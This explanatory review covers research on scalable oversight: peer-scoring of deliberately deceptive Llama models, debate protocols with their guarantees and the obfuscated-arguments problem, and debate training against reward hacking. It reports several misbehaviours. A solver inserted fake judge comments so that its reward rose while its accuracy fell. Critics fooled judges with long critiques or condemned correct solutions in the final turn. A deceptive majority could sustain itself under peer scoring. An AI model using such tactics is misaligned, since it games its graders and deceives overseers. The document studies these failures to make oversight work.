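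For the training experiment, the researchers made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions, with one copy instructed to deceive, and scored the answers using an expert with only 135 million parameters. They paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones to make 120,000 comparisons, then trained the deceptive model on these with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, and more than when a conventional judge with 135 million or 7 billion parameters chose the preferred answers.

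This result shows that the score can identify better answers when most participants are honest. It doesn't test whether learners converge, because the comparisons were fixed in advance and the reward could not change as the model changed.

In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. A smaller, 360-million-parameter expert was less susceptible to this, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. If every participant were learning from these scores, a deceptive majority could sustain itself, like the pair that inverts every report.

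The score was noisy even between one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, with the honest copy scoring higher on 44–81% of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Training on the score in general knowledge might therefore favor less accurate answers.

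### Debates that check a single step

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other. One debater gives an answer, another attacks it, and a judge who could not have solved the problem decides who wins. The judge doesn't have to examine the whole argument if the opponent can point to the faulty part.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turned this idea into a protocol with guarantees. The first debater writes out every step of a long computation. The second names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the judge's answers are deterministic, an honest debater can always win, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the computation. Either debater can play honestly with a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited power.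 *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that need only one debater.

The opponent's skill determines how useful the reward is to a learner. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and that a debater earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If the judge checked one step at random, a learner making such arguments would lose only once in 1,000 times on average. If the opponent instead names the false step with probability c, the average reward for the false argument is 1 − c, while a correct argument always earns 1. The reward gap is therefore c, which starts small if the opponent is poor at finding errors and grows as the opponent learns.

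Human judgments also vary, and a second version of the protocol is designed to handle this. In the paper's example, the first debater is a model that reviews studies of caffeine and learning and has to exclude those with clear flaws. For each study, it states the share of people who would call the study flawed, say three quarters. If the opponent objects, human raters assess that one study, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to its estimate.

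In this version, an honest debater can win with probability at least 3/5 if its claim is true, and an honest opponent can keep a false claim's chance of winning to at most 2/5. This is as noisy as a grader that flips 40% of its verdicts, so a modest number of debates is enough to reveal the difference between true and false claims. But the constants in the published protocol imply that judging the disputed step precisely enough takes roughly 20 million judgments, even when the final answer is no more sensitive to errors than the individual judgments are. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

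### When neither debater can find the flaw

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent has no practical way to tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

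*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an easier task. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one subclaim to examine further and claims that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains reward in proportion to the error if it is right about the direction, and loses reward if it is wrong. This continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to check.

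If one of ten subclaims is false and the estimator can't tell which, it can give each a 90% chance of being true. A prover that can't tell either will usually pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so the prover gains little from obfuscation.

This protection can also hurt honest provers, because the estimator can assign low probabilities to the parts of a valid argument. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has stability 4. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after the researchers found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

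Under these conditions, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

where d is the depth of the debate. As in rational proofs, such a guarantee may be too small to learn from. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, it is 1/256, while payments in the final round can be as large as 1. If single payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take about 16,000 debates for this average to equal one standard deviation of the noise. At a depth of 5, it would take about 4 million.

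Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the prover is almost always correct in every approximate equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. They conclude that developers can train truthful provers with methods that converge to such equilibria. The theorem doesn't show that gradient training of language models converges to such an equilibrium.

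### An attempt to train prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol with small language models. The main experiment used two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator. They debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words, and two stronger commercial models judged the final subclaims. The estimator learned directly from these verdicts by minimizing its Brier score. The prover learned by GRPO with a KL penalty.

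Neither model learned much in up to 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Their estimators' Brier scores kept fluctuating, and their provers' rewards stayed near zero.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to an "incentive-optimization mismatch", in which an equilibrium exists but gradient training cannot reach it. They say the failures are structural and not caused by scale. Their general point is sound, because the theorem assumes that training finds good responses. But the experiment is poor evidence for the mismatch because the learners barely changed during training. If the protocol's incentives had trained the prover to behave worse, its behavior should have changed.

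The estimator's failure is even harder to blame on incentives, because its task was ordinary supervised learning: predicting supplied labels. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, its estimates were all near 50%, even though it had the passage in its prompt. This suggests the model was too weak, the labels were too noisy or the training was too short.

The training was short. The prover's weights changed once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations contained only 20 updates. Many of the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, which made the judges' verdicts less informative. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and weak supervision of the subclaims among their study's limitations, and they did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments. They recommend making the final checks reliable and training the estimator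 separately before training the two together.

### Debate training that worked

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, used a simpler debate and much stronger models. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems and critiqued the solutions, using the same weights for both roles. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The researchers sampled its verdict eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic received the rest.

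The solver received no reward based on the true answers, which served only to measure progress. For comparison, the researchers trained one set of models with the judge but no critic, and another model directly on the true answers.

| Reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Held steady |
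| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Leveled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer.

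The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the stated 99.9% probability that debate is better is too high because the calculation assumes that answers to the same problem are independent. The lasting accuracy is the more important result, but slower learning may explain part of it. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A run without a critic at the same learning rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning.

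Other tests suggest that the critic matters. In preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the solver could also reply to the critique.

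In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak. This is encouraging, but a model that follows an instruction to be wrong may be easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

### Truthful solutions from an untruthful critic

The rewards in these debates don't favor truth for both players, because the critic earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic either to confirm correct solutions or to argue against every solution, but the trained critics behaved the same way under both prompts. They pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over wording, and by the end they rarely conceded that a solution was right.

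Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept this. They plan to deploy only the solver's first answer, so the critic may lie as long as its attacks make that answer more reliable. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible for one side.

In preliminary runs without a length limit, however, the critic wrote long critiques that fooled the judge, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. So the main runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that such limits may also exclude valid objections.

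Kenton and colleagues found it difficult to reward honest criticism. They trained a critic on the true answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it did so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing a judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar 2026 experiment by another team, which used an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, a Llama judge with 8 billion, and an easier set of mathematics problems. In a run with a single random seed, the solver's final accuracy was between the accuracies reached by training with the judge alone and by training on true answers. But in four-turn debates, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to agree with the solution at first and then condemn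 it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver kept improving because its reward depends on the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions, as with any error-prone grader. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic reduces these rates to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn 0.3 more on average than wrong ones. If the critic learned to get correct and wrong solutions rejected equally often, this gap would disappear and the solver would have no incentive to be right.

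Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments partly to the other team's starting model, which could already solve and judge most of the problems. They think this led the team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Another likely reason for the difference is that Kenton and colleagues limited critiques, since their critic also took over when they removed those limits.
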